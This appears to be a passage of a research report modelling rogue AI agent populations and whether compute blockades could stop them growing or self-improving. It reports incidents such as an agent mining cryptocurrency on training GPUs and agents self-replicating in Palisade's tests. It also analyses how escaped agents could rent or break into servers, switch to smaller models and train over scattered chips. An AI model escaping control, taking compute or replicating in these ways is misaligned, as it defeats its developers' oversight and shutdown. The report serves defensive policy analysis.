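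Alibaba's ROME came closer to taking computing power for itself. During training, the agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that its developers had given it for other work. Mining could in principle earn money to rent other chips, but these GPUs still belonged to the people running the experiment, who could switch them off.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that neoclouds would be the next target. They are a plausible target because they have many chips for rent. An agent that got onto a neocloud could keep running after its developer had shut down every copy on its own servers. But no agent in these incidents moved itself onto a neocloud.

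Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman's report: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* takes this to mean that none exists anywhere, but it could mean only that the researchers had not built one. A rogue agent that paid its bills and caused no trouble would look like any other customer. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence that no large population of rogue agents is running on rented chips, but much weaker evidence that there are none.

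## Models of when a population of agents grows or dies out

A few rogue agents would be a minor problem if they vanished within months, but a serious one if they became thousands. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a model of animal populations to explore which would happen. They find that a population of agents that help one another may need a minimum size to grow. If so, a blockade could make the population die out by keeping it below that size, even if the blockade never reached the last few thousand chips.

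### Agents that work alone

Crawley and Tanaka count a population in units, each of which is one active AI system, with its model, tools and compute, that can help add further systems. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as a single system. A copied file of weights doesn't count until it is running and the new system can take part in later attempts to add systems. A population can also grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running, as in the Hugging Face incident.

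In the simpler version of the model, units don't cooperate. During each interval, every unit makes one attempt to add others. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ units on average. Over the same interval the population loses a share μ of its units, because defenders find them or their access to computing power ends. If N is the number of units and τ is the length of the interval, the population changes at this rate:

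τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if κq is greater than μ. For example, if a success adds two units and one attempt in ten succeeds, each unit adds 0.2 units per interval on average. The population grows if it loses 15% of its units per interval and shrinks if it loses 25%. Its size doesn't affect whether it grows, because a thousand units have a hundred times the additions and losses of ten units. A developer could therefore learn from tests of single agents whether a large population would grow.

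### Agents that work together

Cooperation changes this. In the second version, all N units work on one shared attempt per interval, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success lets every unit add κ others, so the population gains κN units:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population now grows only if p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. If κ is no larger than μ, the population shrinks even when every attempt succeeds.

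To estimate p(N), they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra step multiplies the number of paths to check, so the work grows exponentially with the depth of the search. They also assume that each extra step solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. These assumptions imply steeply diminishing returns, and a population may have to multiply its work several times over to gain a few percentage points of success. If work is proportional to the number of units, the result is:

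p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^−β

Here N_ref is the size of a population that someone has tested, and p_ref is its success rate. The collaboration gain, β, measures how much the units benefit from greater numbers. Each doubling of the population multiplies its chance of failure by 2^−β. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

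In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that 10% of their attempts succeed. Growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035, so each doubling reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%. The critical population is then:

16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) = 16 × 1.125^28.6 ≈ 463

A population would need more than 463 units to grow and would die out with fewer, although the agents are identical in both cases. The laboratory would see its 16 agents fail to sustain themselves and might wrongly conclude that any number of agents would fail. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, named after one of the two researchers who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

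### How much the figure of 463 depends on its inputs

Crawley and Tanaka chose these values for illustration. They call their theory a toy and don't claim that any current population is near a threshold. Small changes to the inputs change the result a lot, as the next table shows. The first four changes apply their formula to other inputs, and the last three are variants they worked out themselves.

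| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Growth requires 15% success | 82 |
| Growth requires 30% success | 21,000 |
| β is 0.025 | 1,780 |
| β is 0.069 | 88 |
| Units partly duplicate one another's work | 1,714 |
| A shared bottleneck limits the total work | 550 |
| Very large populations get in their own way | 761, but above 2,610 the population shrinks again |

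The two alternative values of β come from the only public data on teams of hacking agents that Crawley and Tanaka could use. OpenAI reported how often one, four and sixteen copies of GPT-5.6 Sol produced a working exploit for a known software flaw, at five levels of reasoning effort. The fitted values of β range from 0.025 to 0.069, compared with 0.113 to 0.328 on a test of difficult web searches. Each fit uses three points, which many other curves would match equally well, and neither test involves adding units to a population.

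The data also cover far too few agents. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, over 600 times as many as in its published hacking tests. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want laboratories to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measure how their success changes. Those measurements would replace the guesses in the formula, at least for a laboratory's own models.

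In a different model, cooperation between agents also produces a threshold. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, simulated two kinds of agent. Each agent leaves 0.75 successors on average, with a chance of one more if it meets an agent of the other kind. Either kind alone fell from 256 agents to about eight within 12 generations. When 256 of each started together, both grew to about 5,000 in all 32 runs. By Cadotte's formula, the threshold when both kinds start in equal numbers is 128 of each. But Cadotte chose the size of the benefit from meeting, so the simulation doesn't show that real agents would cooperate this well.

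Crawley and Tanaka's main model assumes that κ and μ are constant. It therefore assumes that a large population is no easier to find than a small one, whereas Ngo argues that bigger operations attract more attention. It also assumes that the chips never run out. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that κ should depend on N if computing power becomes scarce, as it would under a blockade.

### Blocking attempts at random

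The next three calculations extend Crawley and Tanaka's equations to a blockade, which their paper does not model. The calculations differ in their assumptions about how agents look for chips. None of the coverage figures comes from the paper.

Suppose that agents can't tell which chips the blockade covers, so a share c of their attempts fails for that reason alone. For units that work alone, the chance of success falls from q to (1 − c)q. Growth stops when κq(1 − c) drops below μ, which means:

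c > 1 − μ/(κq)

If a population of agents would gain three agents for each one it lost without a blockade, the blockade's coverage must exceed 1 − 1/3, or about 67%, for the population to shrink. At a hundred gained for each one lost, coverage must exceed 99%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate the share of people who must be immune for a disease to stop spreading. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly treats withheld computing power as a cut in the number of offspring each AI system can produce.

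Palisade's experiments give a rough idea of how large the ratio could be. A copy that made an attempt every 45 minutes and went unnoticed for ten days would make 320 attempts. At 6%, the lowest success rate Palisade measured along its chain, the ratio would be 19 additions per loss, and the blockade would need 95% coverage. At 33%, it would need 99.1%. The researchers had made the servers in these experiments vulnerable, so both the ratio and the coverage needed should be much lower among ordinary servers.

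In Crawley and Tanaka's example, random blocking is far more effective against units that work together. Blocking a fraction c of attempts raises the success rate needed for growth from 20% to 20%/(1 − c). Blocking a quarter of attempts raises the critical population from 463 to about 5,600. Blocking half raises it to 1.7 million, because β is so small that the population must become enormous to go from 20% success to 40%. If 80% of attempts are blocked, no population can grow.

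These results assume that a blocked attempt takes an agent as long as a successful one. If an agent could learn within a minute that a chip was off limits, then at 99% coverage it would search for about 100 minutes before each 45-minute installation. The blockade would slow it by a factor of about three instead of a hundred.

### Running out of room

At the other extreme, agents find the uncovered chips without wasting any time, so coverage does not affect their success rate until every uncovered chip is in use. The important quantity is the room, K, which is the number of units that the uncovered chips can run.

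At eight GPUs per unit, 463 units need 3,704 GPUs. That is 0.37% of a stock of one million, so the threshold is 99.63% coverage. If coverage is higher, the population can't reach 463 units, and any smaller population dies out. If coverage is lower, a population that has passed 463 units can keep growing until the chips run out.

But in this model every population below the threshold of 463 tends to shrink, so one escaped agent would not lead to a population that large without unusual luck. A population could also start above the threshold, for example through a mass escape. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would have been enough in this example. If agents only ever escaped one at a time and could not sustain themselves until there were hundreds, they would usually die out even without a blockade.

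Eight GPUs per unit is also a cautious estimate, since an attacker could need fewer. If eleven units shared each server of eight H200s, 463 units would fit on 43 servers with 344 GPUs, and the threshold would rise to 99.97%. One rack of 72 GB300s could hold nearly nine times as many agents as the critical population. But the model assumes small, steady losses, and the rack's owner could remove every unit at once.

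If agents can replace themselves without help, they have no critical population, and limiting the available chips only caps their number. The 99.63% threshold therefore applies only if rogue agents need one another to grow. Even if they don't, covering 99.99% of a million chips would leave room for only 12 agents, few enough that they could die out by chance.

### When the last chips are harder to get

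Agents would probably neither search blindly nor find every uncovered chip at once. The easiest machines would go first. Later attempts would more often meet a chip already in use, an alert owner or a higher price. Ecologists commonly represent this kind of crowding by letting additions fall in proportion to the room already taken. Applied here, κ becomes κ(1 − N/K), and growth requires:

(1 − N/K) × p(N) > 0.20

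Solving for K gives the room that a population of a given size needs in order to grow:

K > N / (1 − 0.20/p(N))

| Units running | Chance of success, p(N) | Room needed, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 463 | 20.0% | no amount is enough |
| 600 | 20.7% | 17,200 |
| 800 | 21.5% | 11,400 |
| 1,110 | 22.4% | 10,300 |
| 1,500 | 23.2% | 10,800 |
| 2,500 | 24.6% | 13,400 |

A population can grow only if it has room of at least about 10,300 units, which is enough for a population of around 1,110. At eight GPUs per unit, that is about 82,500 GPUs, or 8% of a million. Coverage of about 92% would therefore make a population of any starting size shrink.

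The room needed is 22 times the critical population because 463 units only just replace their losses when all the chips are free, and any crowding makes them decline. A larger population would succeed more often, but it would also take up more of the chips. At 90% coverage, populations between about 720 and 2,200 units could grow, and they would level off near 2,200, although the chips could run 12,500. At 80% coverage, the range would be 540 to 6,500.

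Nobody has measured how crowding affects AI agents, and the proportional rule is only the simplest assumption. If nine-tenths of the chips were as easy to get as the first few, the answer would be much closer to 99.63%. If a few badly protected servers were easy to get and the rest were hard to get, less than 92% might be enough.

### Which coverage figure to believe

The size of the stock affects the three calculations differently. The table below gives the coverage that would stop growth for three of the stocks described earlier: a guess at what is available to rent at short notice (100,000 GPUs), a large part of the neocloud market (one million GPUs) and everything sold by the end of 2025 (20 million H100e, treated here as GPUs).

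| Assumption | 100,000 | 1 million | 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random blocking, additions three times losses | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Random blocking, additions a hundred times losses | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Agents find every uncovered chip | 96.3% | 99.63% | 99.98% |
| Additions fall as the chips fill up | 18% | 92% | 99.6% |

The limit for random blocking is a percentage because each attempt draws from the whole stock. The other two limits are fixed numbers of chips, 3,704 and 82,500, which become a smaller share of the stock as it grows. If the stock grew from 1 million to 2.6 million chips in a year, the share that would have to be blocked would rise from 99.63% to 99.86% under the first of these limits and from 92% to 97% under the second.

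The most important unknown is whether a single agent can replace itself before defenders remove it. If it can, the last two rows of the table don't apply, and a blockade can stop growth only by making attempts fail or by leaving almost no chips. Palisade's tests don't establish whether an agent can replace itself in time on real, defended servers.

The effect of blocking also depends on how much time an agent loses to each refusal. An agent that has to rent its chips might learn of a refusal at sign-up and try the next company within minutes, so blocking it in most of the market would not slow it much. An agent that breaks into servers might spend hours on a machine before the owner's defences stop it. Random blocking describes this second case better, with coverage measured by how many owners can detect and remove an intruder.

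Crowding probably matters most in the rental market, where agents would have to outbid lawful customers. Researchers could test this by running agents in an isolated network with a fixed number of machines and recording how the agents' success rate changes as the machines fill up.

### Agents that are already running

A blockade that stops growth may not affect agents already running on chips it doesn't cover. How long those agents keep running depends on μ, the rate at which defenders find them or their access fails.

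Suppose that 1,000 units are running when a blockade begins and that each has a 50% chance of being lost every ten days, the median time Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion. If the blockade kept any new units from being added, about one would remain after 100 days. There would be a 38% chance that none remained by then, and a 97% chance after 150 days. Rented machines could last longer. At the 25% monthly chance of discovery assumed earlier, 1,000 units would take two years to fall to one.

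If some attempts still succeed, the decline is slower. The next table uses the ten-day figure and assumes that, without a blockade, additions would be three times losses, so growth stops at 67% coverage.

| Coverage | New units for every 100 lost | Days until about one of 1,000 is left |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 60 | 250 |
| 90% | 30 | 140 |
| 99% | 3 | 100 |

Coverage just above the threshold stops growth but leaves rogue agents in operation for almost three years. Raising coverage from 70% to 90% shortens their survival by 860 days, while raising it from 90% to 99% shortens it by only about 40 more. After that, faster detection would help more than further coverage. If the half-life fell from ten days to five and new additions remained negligible, the population would disappear in half the time.

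Some units will also be harder to find than others. If 900 of the 1,000 had a half-life of ten days and the other 100 had a half-life of a year, about 84 would remain after 100 days, nearly all of them from the second group. Cadotte compares this with antimicrobial treatment, which can clear susceptible bacteria while resistant strains survive and cause later infections. With a half-life of a year, the remaining units would take years to find, though defenders who had watched the total fall by 92% might expect to finish in another month or two.

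New escapes could also keep a population going when every group of rogue agents is shrinking. In Cadotte's model, U is the number of unauthorised agents, each leaves b successors on average in the next period, and F new ones arrive from outside:

U next period = bU + F

If b is less than one, U settles at F/(1 − b). Ten escapes a month and a b of 0.75 would sustain 40 rogue agents indefinitely, even though each group of escapees would eventually die out. If a constant share of lawful agents escaped and the number of lawful agents kept growing, the number of rogue agents would eventually grow at the same rate, such as tripling every year. A blockade can lower b by making it harder for escaped agents to multiply, but only better security at the developers can lower F.

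### Agents that need fewer chips

All the thresholds above assume that the agents stay the same. Cadotte argues that controls also influence which agents leave the most successors. Limits on resources can favour variants that get them in other ways. More efficient software, or software that runs on more kinds of device, can weaken a defence based on scarce hardware. Cadotte doesn't model agents that differ in how much computing power they need, but the argument suggests that a blockade would favour those that need less. When chips are scarce, a variant that needs one GPU can start on machines where an eight-GPU variant can't, and eight copies of it can run on the GPUs that one copy of the larger variant would need.

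Under Cadotte's equations for two competing variants, a small advantage is enough for one variant to become the majority. If a frugal variant starts as 1% of the population and leaves twice as many successors as the others, it becomes the majority after seven generations. Palisade's copies took about an hour per hop, and at that pace seven generations could pass within a day. At the pace Anthropic estimated for household devices, they would take weeks.

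There is some experimental evidence that selection reduces the computation replicators need to copy themselves. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, bred tiny language models, each of which writes out a program that trains its offspring. In one line of descent, which Hintze selected for accurate copying with little computation, the number of operations per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. This was partly because the models lost their attention layer, which relates one part of a text to another. They could copy themselves without it because they only needed to reproduce a fixed text. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), populations of simple self-copying programs also shifted towards more compact forms, partly because compact programs tolerated copying errors better.

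Another of Hintze's experiments resembles a blockade more closely. Each of 100 models received the same amount of computation and used whatever was left after its own training to produce offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, but they reduced the computation needed for training only from 15.6 trillion operations to 14.5 trillion. These models had much more to gain from copying themselves accurately than from using less computation. Real agents might likewise gain more from making fewer mistakes than from using fewer chips.

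Using too little computing power per agent can also end a population. When Hintze selected for speed alone, a variant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. A rogue agent that moved to too small a model could fail the same way, leaving many copies too weak to make more.

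Hintze's models had at most 1.2 million parameters, less than a twenty-thousandth of the size of the smallest model that replicated in Palisade's tests. They also evolved because each copy contained errors. An agent that copies its weights exactly passes on no such variation, so selection can't change the population. But agents could switch models deliberately, as when Claude installed Qwen in Palisade's experiments. An agent short of chips could choose an even smaller model, so a population could reduce its computing needs in one step, without waiting for a rare variant to spread.

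If each agent ran on one GPU instead of eight, stopping growth in a stock of one million chips would require higher coverage. The required coverage would rise from 99.63% to 99.95% if agents find every uncovered chip, and from 92% to 99% if additions fall as the chips fill up. Both increases assume that the smaller agents are as capable as the larger ones, which is unlikely.

If the smaller agents were less capable, more of them would be needed. Suppose that 16 one-GPU units succeeded in 5% of their attempts instead of 10%. The critical population would rise from 463 to about 2,170, but these units would need only about 2,170 GPUs, compared with 3,704 for the larger ones. If their success rate fell below about 3.2%, they would need more GPUs in total than the agents they had replaced.

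## Calculations of the compute that self-improvement needs

Rogue agents that only copy themselves stay as capable as the model they run. A single server is enough to fine-tune a fairly small model. Training a new model to match a good open one takes at least a thousand well-connected chips, and the largest developers use hundreds of thousands for research. A blockade much too weak to eliminate rogue agents could still keep them well behind the leading developers, at least while those developers keep improving their models.

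### How long training takes on the leftover chips

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For a language model, that is roughly:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data

The time needed is then:

training time = operations / (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

An H100's theoretical maximum is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the speed Epoch AI uses to define one H100e. Real training is much slower because chips wait for data and for one another. The times in the table below are based on 400 trillion useful operations a second, about a fifth of the maximum. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses 30% of the maximum, which would make every time in the table about a third shorter.

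DeepSeek V3, an open model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the formula took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

| Chips in one cluster | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 11 hours | 3 days | 72 days |
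| 10,000 | 10 days | 58 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 95 days | 19 months | 40 years |
| 8 | 33 years | 200 years | 5,000 years |

If the world has 20 million H100e, a blockade covering 99% of them leaves 200,000, one covering 99.95% leaves 10,000, and one covering 99.995% leaves 1,000. Even under a 99.95% blockade, rogue agents could repeat GPT-4's training in two months if they had all the leftover chips in one place. The resulting model would be better than GPT-4, because training methods have improved since 2023. But a run as large as Grok 4's would take so long that the model would be badly out of date when it was finished.

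Eight chips also have too little memory for a large training run. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights and the numbers used to adjust them. Inference at 4 bits needs only half a byte per parameter. Eight H100s could therefore train a model of at most about 40 billion parameters with that training method. Training DeepSeek V3 the same way would take the memory of at least 134 H100s.

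Money is another limit. A GPT-4-scale training run takes about 14 million chip-hours, which would cost $28 million at $2 per chip-hour. If each rogue agent had $1,000 a month left after paying for its own chips, about 2,300 agents would have to save for a year to pay for the run. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million.

### Adapting a model that already exists

Agents can fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples. Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model that copied itself in Palisade's tests, would need about 430 GB of memory for ordinary fine-tuning, so it fits on eight H100s. Training it on a billion tokens would take 14 hours and cost around $225, while a hundred billion tokens would take 59 days and cost $22,500.

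Larger models need a training method that uses less memory, in which the original weights stay fixed and only a small set of added weights changes. With this method, a server with eight H200s should have enough memory to train Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits per parameter, and training on a billion tokens would take about a day.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without a ready-made set of good examples. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the computing time goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. This work suits scattered chips because the machines can work separately and use a version of the model that is a few updates old.

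The largest run of this kind spread over the internet was INTELLECT-2, by the start-up Prime Intellect. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes (separate computers) generated the attempts used to improve QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. These nodes used four times as much computing power in total as the nodes that updated the weights. At 16 bytes of memory per parameter, the updates would fit on a single server with eight H100s, and each machine generating attempts could run on one H100. Prime Intellect used a central cluster for its next, larger run, INTELLECT-3.

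A blockade with 99% or even 99.9% coverage could hardly prevent training on this scale. The gains could matter a great deal to an agent trying to survive, because small differences in reliability add up over a long task. But reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, so agents might improve at programming while remaining poor at judging whom to trust or when to stay quiet.

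Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, similarly distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think rapid progress is more likely to come first in the narrow abilities, although it could eventually spread to the broad ones.

Agents can also replace their model with a better one that somebody else has trained. The best open models trail the closed ones by only months, so agents on one or two servers can get most of the frontier's progress by waiting for new open models and downloading them. This kind of improvement hardly depends on how much computing power a blockade leaves, as long as the agents can run the new model.

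### Training across scattered servers

The training times in the table are for one well-connected cluster, but the chips a blockade misses might be spread over thousands of sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange their updates after every batch of data. Epoch AI calculates that at 60 megabits a second, about the upload speed of a typical home connection, the exchanges needed to train a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take 5,000 years.

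A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the accumulated changes. Developers can also compress these changes. Pluralis Research instead divides one model among many machines so that none has to hold all of it.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by large companies that link their own data centres from training by communities over the internet. Companies have already trained several frontier models across multiple data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The organisers of a blockade would first enlist the companies that own such sites, so community training is a better guide to what rogue agents could do.

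Community training runs have been small so far. At the end of 2025, the largest had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the amount used to train Grok 4. One of them, INTELLECT-1, produced a model with 10 billion parameters that would score about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI. The original GPT-4 scored 126.

Two later runs show how much hardware such projects can bring together. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, describes a 40-day run in which 330 nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. That took 2.6 × 10²² operations, which about 19 H100s could have done in the same time at the speed assumed here. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model with 72 billion parameters that was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. In late 2025, the network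 behind it was running at a speed equal to about 2,250 H100s. At that speed, a GPT-4-scale run would take about eight and a half months.

DiLoCo also becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI extrapolates that training across 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as training in a central cluster. By the same extrapolation, training on 10,000 chips in 1,250 separate servers would need four times as many. Training GPT-4 on those servers would take nearly eight months instead of 58 days, and training Grok 4 would take 16 years.

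Even these times may be too short, because DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which limits a server with eight H100s to about 40 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that Pluralis's method works for models with hundreds of billions. Barnett suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to stop dangerous distributed training.

Google DeepMind has made the method much more tolerant of hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each group of chips sends its changes to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for slower groups. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on benchmarks as models trained in the usual way. The groups could use different generations of chips, and new groups could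 join partway through. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is much slower than links inside a data centre but at least 30 times as fast as a typical home upload.

The researchers also simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With the new method, 88% of the available time went to useful work, compared with 58% for the best ordinary method. But the failures were simulated, and the real experiments used only about a thousand chips.

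A rogue training run would lose servers because defenders took them away. If its 1,250 servers had the ten-day half-life used earlier, it would lose about 87 a day, or one every 17 minutes. Failures in DeepMind's simulation were far more frequent, at one every 26 seconds, but the failed chips came back, whereas the servers taken by defenders would not. Over nearly eight months, the agents would need about 20,000 replacement servers with eight chips each. That is 160,000 chips, most of what a 99% blockade leaves. The training method could cope with the interruptions, but the agents probably couldn't find new servers that fast.

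The run would also be easy to notice, because every server would regularly send large files to the program that combines the changes. Defenders who found that program could trace the servers from its connections. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for such traffic, though he thinks competent adversaries might disguise it.

For an upper limit, Epoch AI looks at what large networks of volunteers and miners have achieved. Folding@home, which used donated computing time to simulate proteins, peaked at a speed equal to about 6,000 H100s, enough to complete a GPT-4-scale training run in about 100 days. The world's Bitcoin hardware is worth about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could train a frontier model. Community training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch does not expect them to catch up this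 decade. The owners of the hardware in these networks wanted to take part, so rogue agents would probably do worse unless many people chose to help them.

### Better algorithms

The estimates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites range widely, from 3 to 60 times a year, partly because they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them, including 3 times a year for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole training process.

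The next table applies four rates to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It shows how many years would pass from then until a training run with the same result would take 100 days on a cluster of each size.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.6 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 60 times | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

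If the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, 10,000 chips would have been enough by the autumn of 2026, but if it falls by a factor of 3, they would not be enough until the end of 2027. Eight chips would be enough about three years later than 10,000 at the faster rate, and six or seven years later at the slower one.

The slowest rate may be the right one for a small cluster. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that pretraining methods improved about 2.5 times a year for models at the frontier but only 1.5 times for small ones. Much of the progress came from methods that work better with more computing power. An agent with eight chips would therefore gain little from a discovery that saved a large laboratory millions of dollars. Another figure in the same paper is more favorable to small clusters. The training time needed to match GPT-2,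 a small model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how progress could stall:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power available for training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing until T rises. If real progress worked this way, a blockade that held T constant would eventually stop rogue agents from improving through training, however good their algorithms became.

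They also offer a more worrying explanation, that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. Agents that expected never to have more than a thousand chips would look for methods that work well with that many, and nobody knows how much they would find.

### Whether agents could improve AI by thinking alone

A model that can automate AI research through inference, the kind Barnett warns about, could read papers, propose new methods and write the code without training anything. A 99% blockade would leave enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But most ideas in AI research fail, and researchers usually find out which ones work by training models and comparing the results.

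How laboratories use their chips suggests that this testing takes a lot of compute. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to experiments and to training that did not directly produce a released model. Chinese companies seem to divide their compute similarly. If rogue agents did the same, developing a model like DeepSeek V3 would take ten times as long as its final run, or 2.6 years on 1,000 chips.

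That tenfold figure may be too high for agents following a published recipe, since other people have already run many of the experiments. The 90% is also what a rich company chose to spend, which may be much more than it needed. Agents with few chips could think longer about each experiment and run fewer of them.

It is still unclear whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily laboratories can substitute researchers for experimental computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They would like laboratories to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

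OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI agents have become much more useful to its researchers, who still have hundreds of thousands of chips for testing the agents' code.

Small experiments would remain possible under a blockade. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 10 hours on eight H100s, so one server could run more than 800 such tests a year. But if the best methods depend on scale, many of the methods that did best in these tests would be of little use in larger models, and some that failed would have worked there.

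Agents could make faster progress on improvements that take little compute to check, such as software that runs a model more efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with such work than with designing new types of model, but they warn that the result can be a short spurt rather than lasting growth. If the chips spend half their time on useful arithmetic, better software can at most double their output. Still, if each chip could run twice as many agents, a blockade would have to raise its coverage from 99% to 99.5% to cancel the effect.

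Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their answer is useful here because rogue agents confined to the chips a blockade misses would be in roughly that position. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year;
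- the increase in research effort that comes from an AI model one ECI point better;
- the effect of better algorithms on the ECI, which they put at 6.5, so that algorithms ten times as efficient add about 15 points.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1, which requires each extra ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive over a period when the company's models gained 16 points, which works out at 9% a point. On these figures, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, but they expect the effect of each extra point to keep growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

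Below the threshold, progress on a fixed number of chips slows but doesn't stop. If the pace of discovery is proportional to research effort, the 9% figure implies that progress would slow to about 37% of its original pace by the time algorithms were ten times as efficient. The 9% figure comes from a company with plenty of chips for experiments, and agents with very few chips might gain less from each improvement in their own ability.

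### Keeping up with the developers

A 99% blockade still leaves a lot of compute in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If rogue agents could get all of the 200,000 H100e outside the blockade and connect them properly, they would have as much compute as the leading AI company had during 2024.

By the end of 2025, however, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e. It split its computing power that year about evenly between research and serving customers, which gives it around 870,000 H100e for research and training. The next table compares this amount with what different levels of coverage would leave.

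| Coverage | H100e left | Compared with OpenAI's research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,000,000 | 2.3 times as much |
| 99% | 200,000 | 23% |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 2.3% |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 0.23% |

The percentages would fall if developers' computing power kept growing faster than the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and expects similar growth in 2026. If OpenAI kept quadrupling each year while the world's stock grew by a factor of 2.6 and coverage stayed at 99%, rogue agents' compute would fall from 23% of OpenAI's research compute to 15% after one year and 10% after two. The decline can't continue indefinitely, because the largest developers would eventually be using most of the world's chips and could then grow only as fast as the total supply.

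A gap in computing power can be converted into a rough delay:

delay in years = log(developer's compute / agents' compute) / log(yearly growth)

If developers have a hundred times as much computing power as the agents and increase the size of their training runs fivefold a year, the agents are 2.9 years behind. If algorithms also improve threefold a year and the agents have the latest algorithms, the delay is about 1.7 years. It would be longer if the developers kept their best methods secret, or if those methods worked poorly on small clusters. The agents would usually do better to download an open model, which is four to eight months behind.

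The agents' own research would add little to this. Suppose that 870,000 H100e of research compute is enough to improve algorithms threefold a year, and that the pace of discovery is proportional to computing power. Agents with 10,000 H100e would then improve their algorithms by only 1.3% a year. Smaller research efforts may be more productive for their size, because large ones often duplicate work. If the pace is instead proportional to the square root of computing power, the agents would improve their algorithms by 13% a year. Both rates are small compared with the threefold progress that the agents could partly copy from published work.

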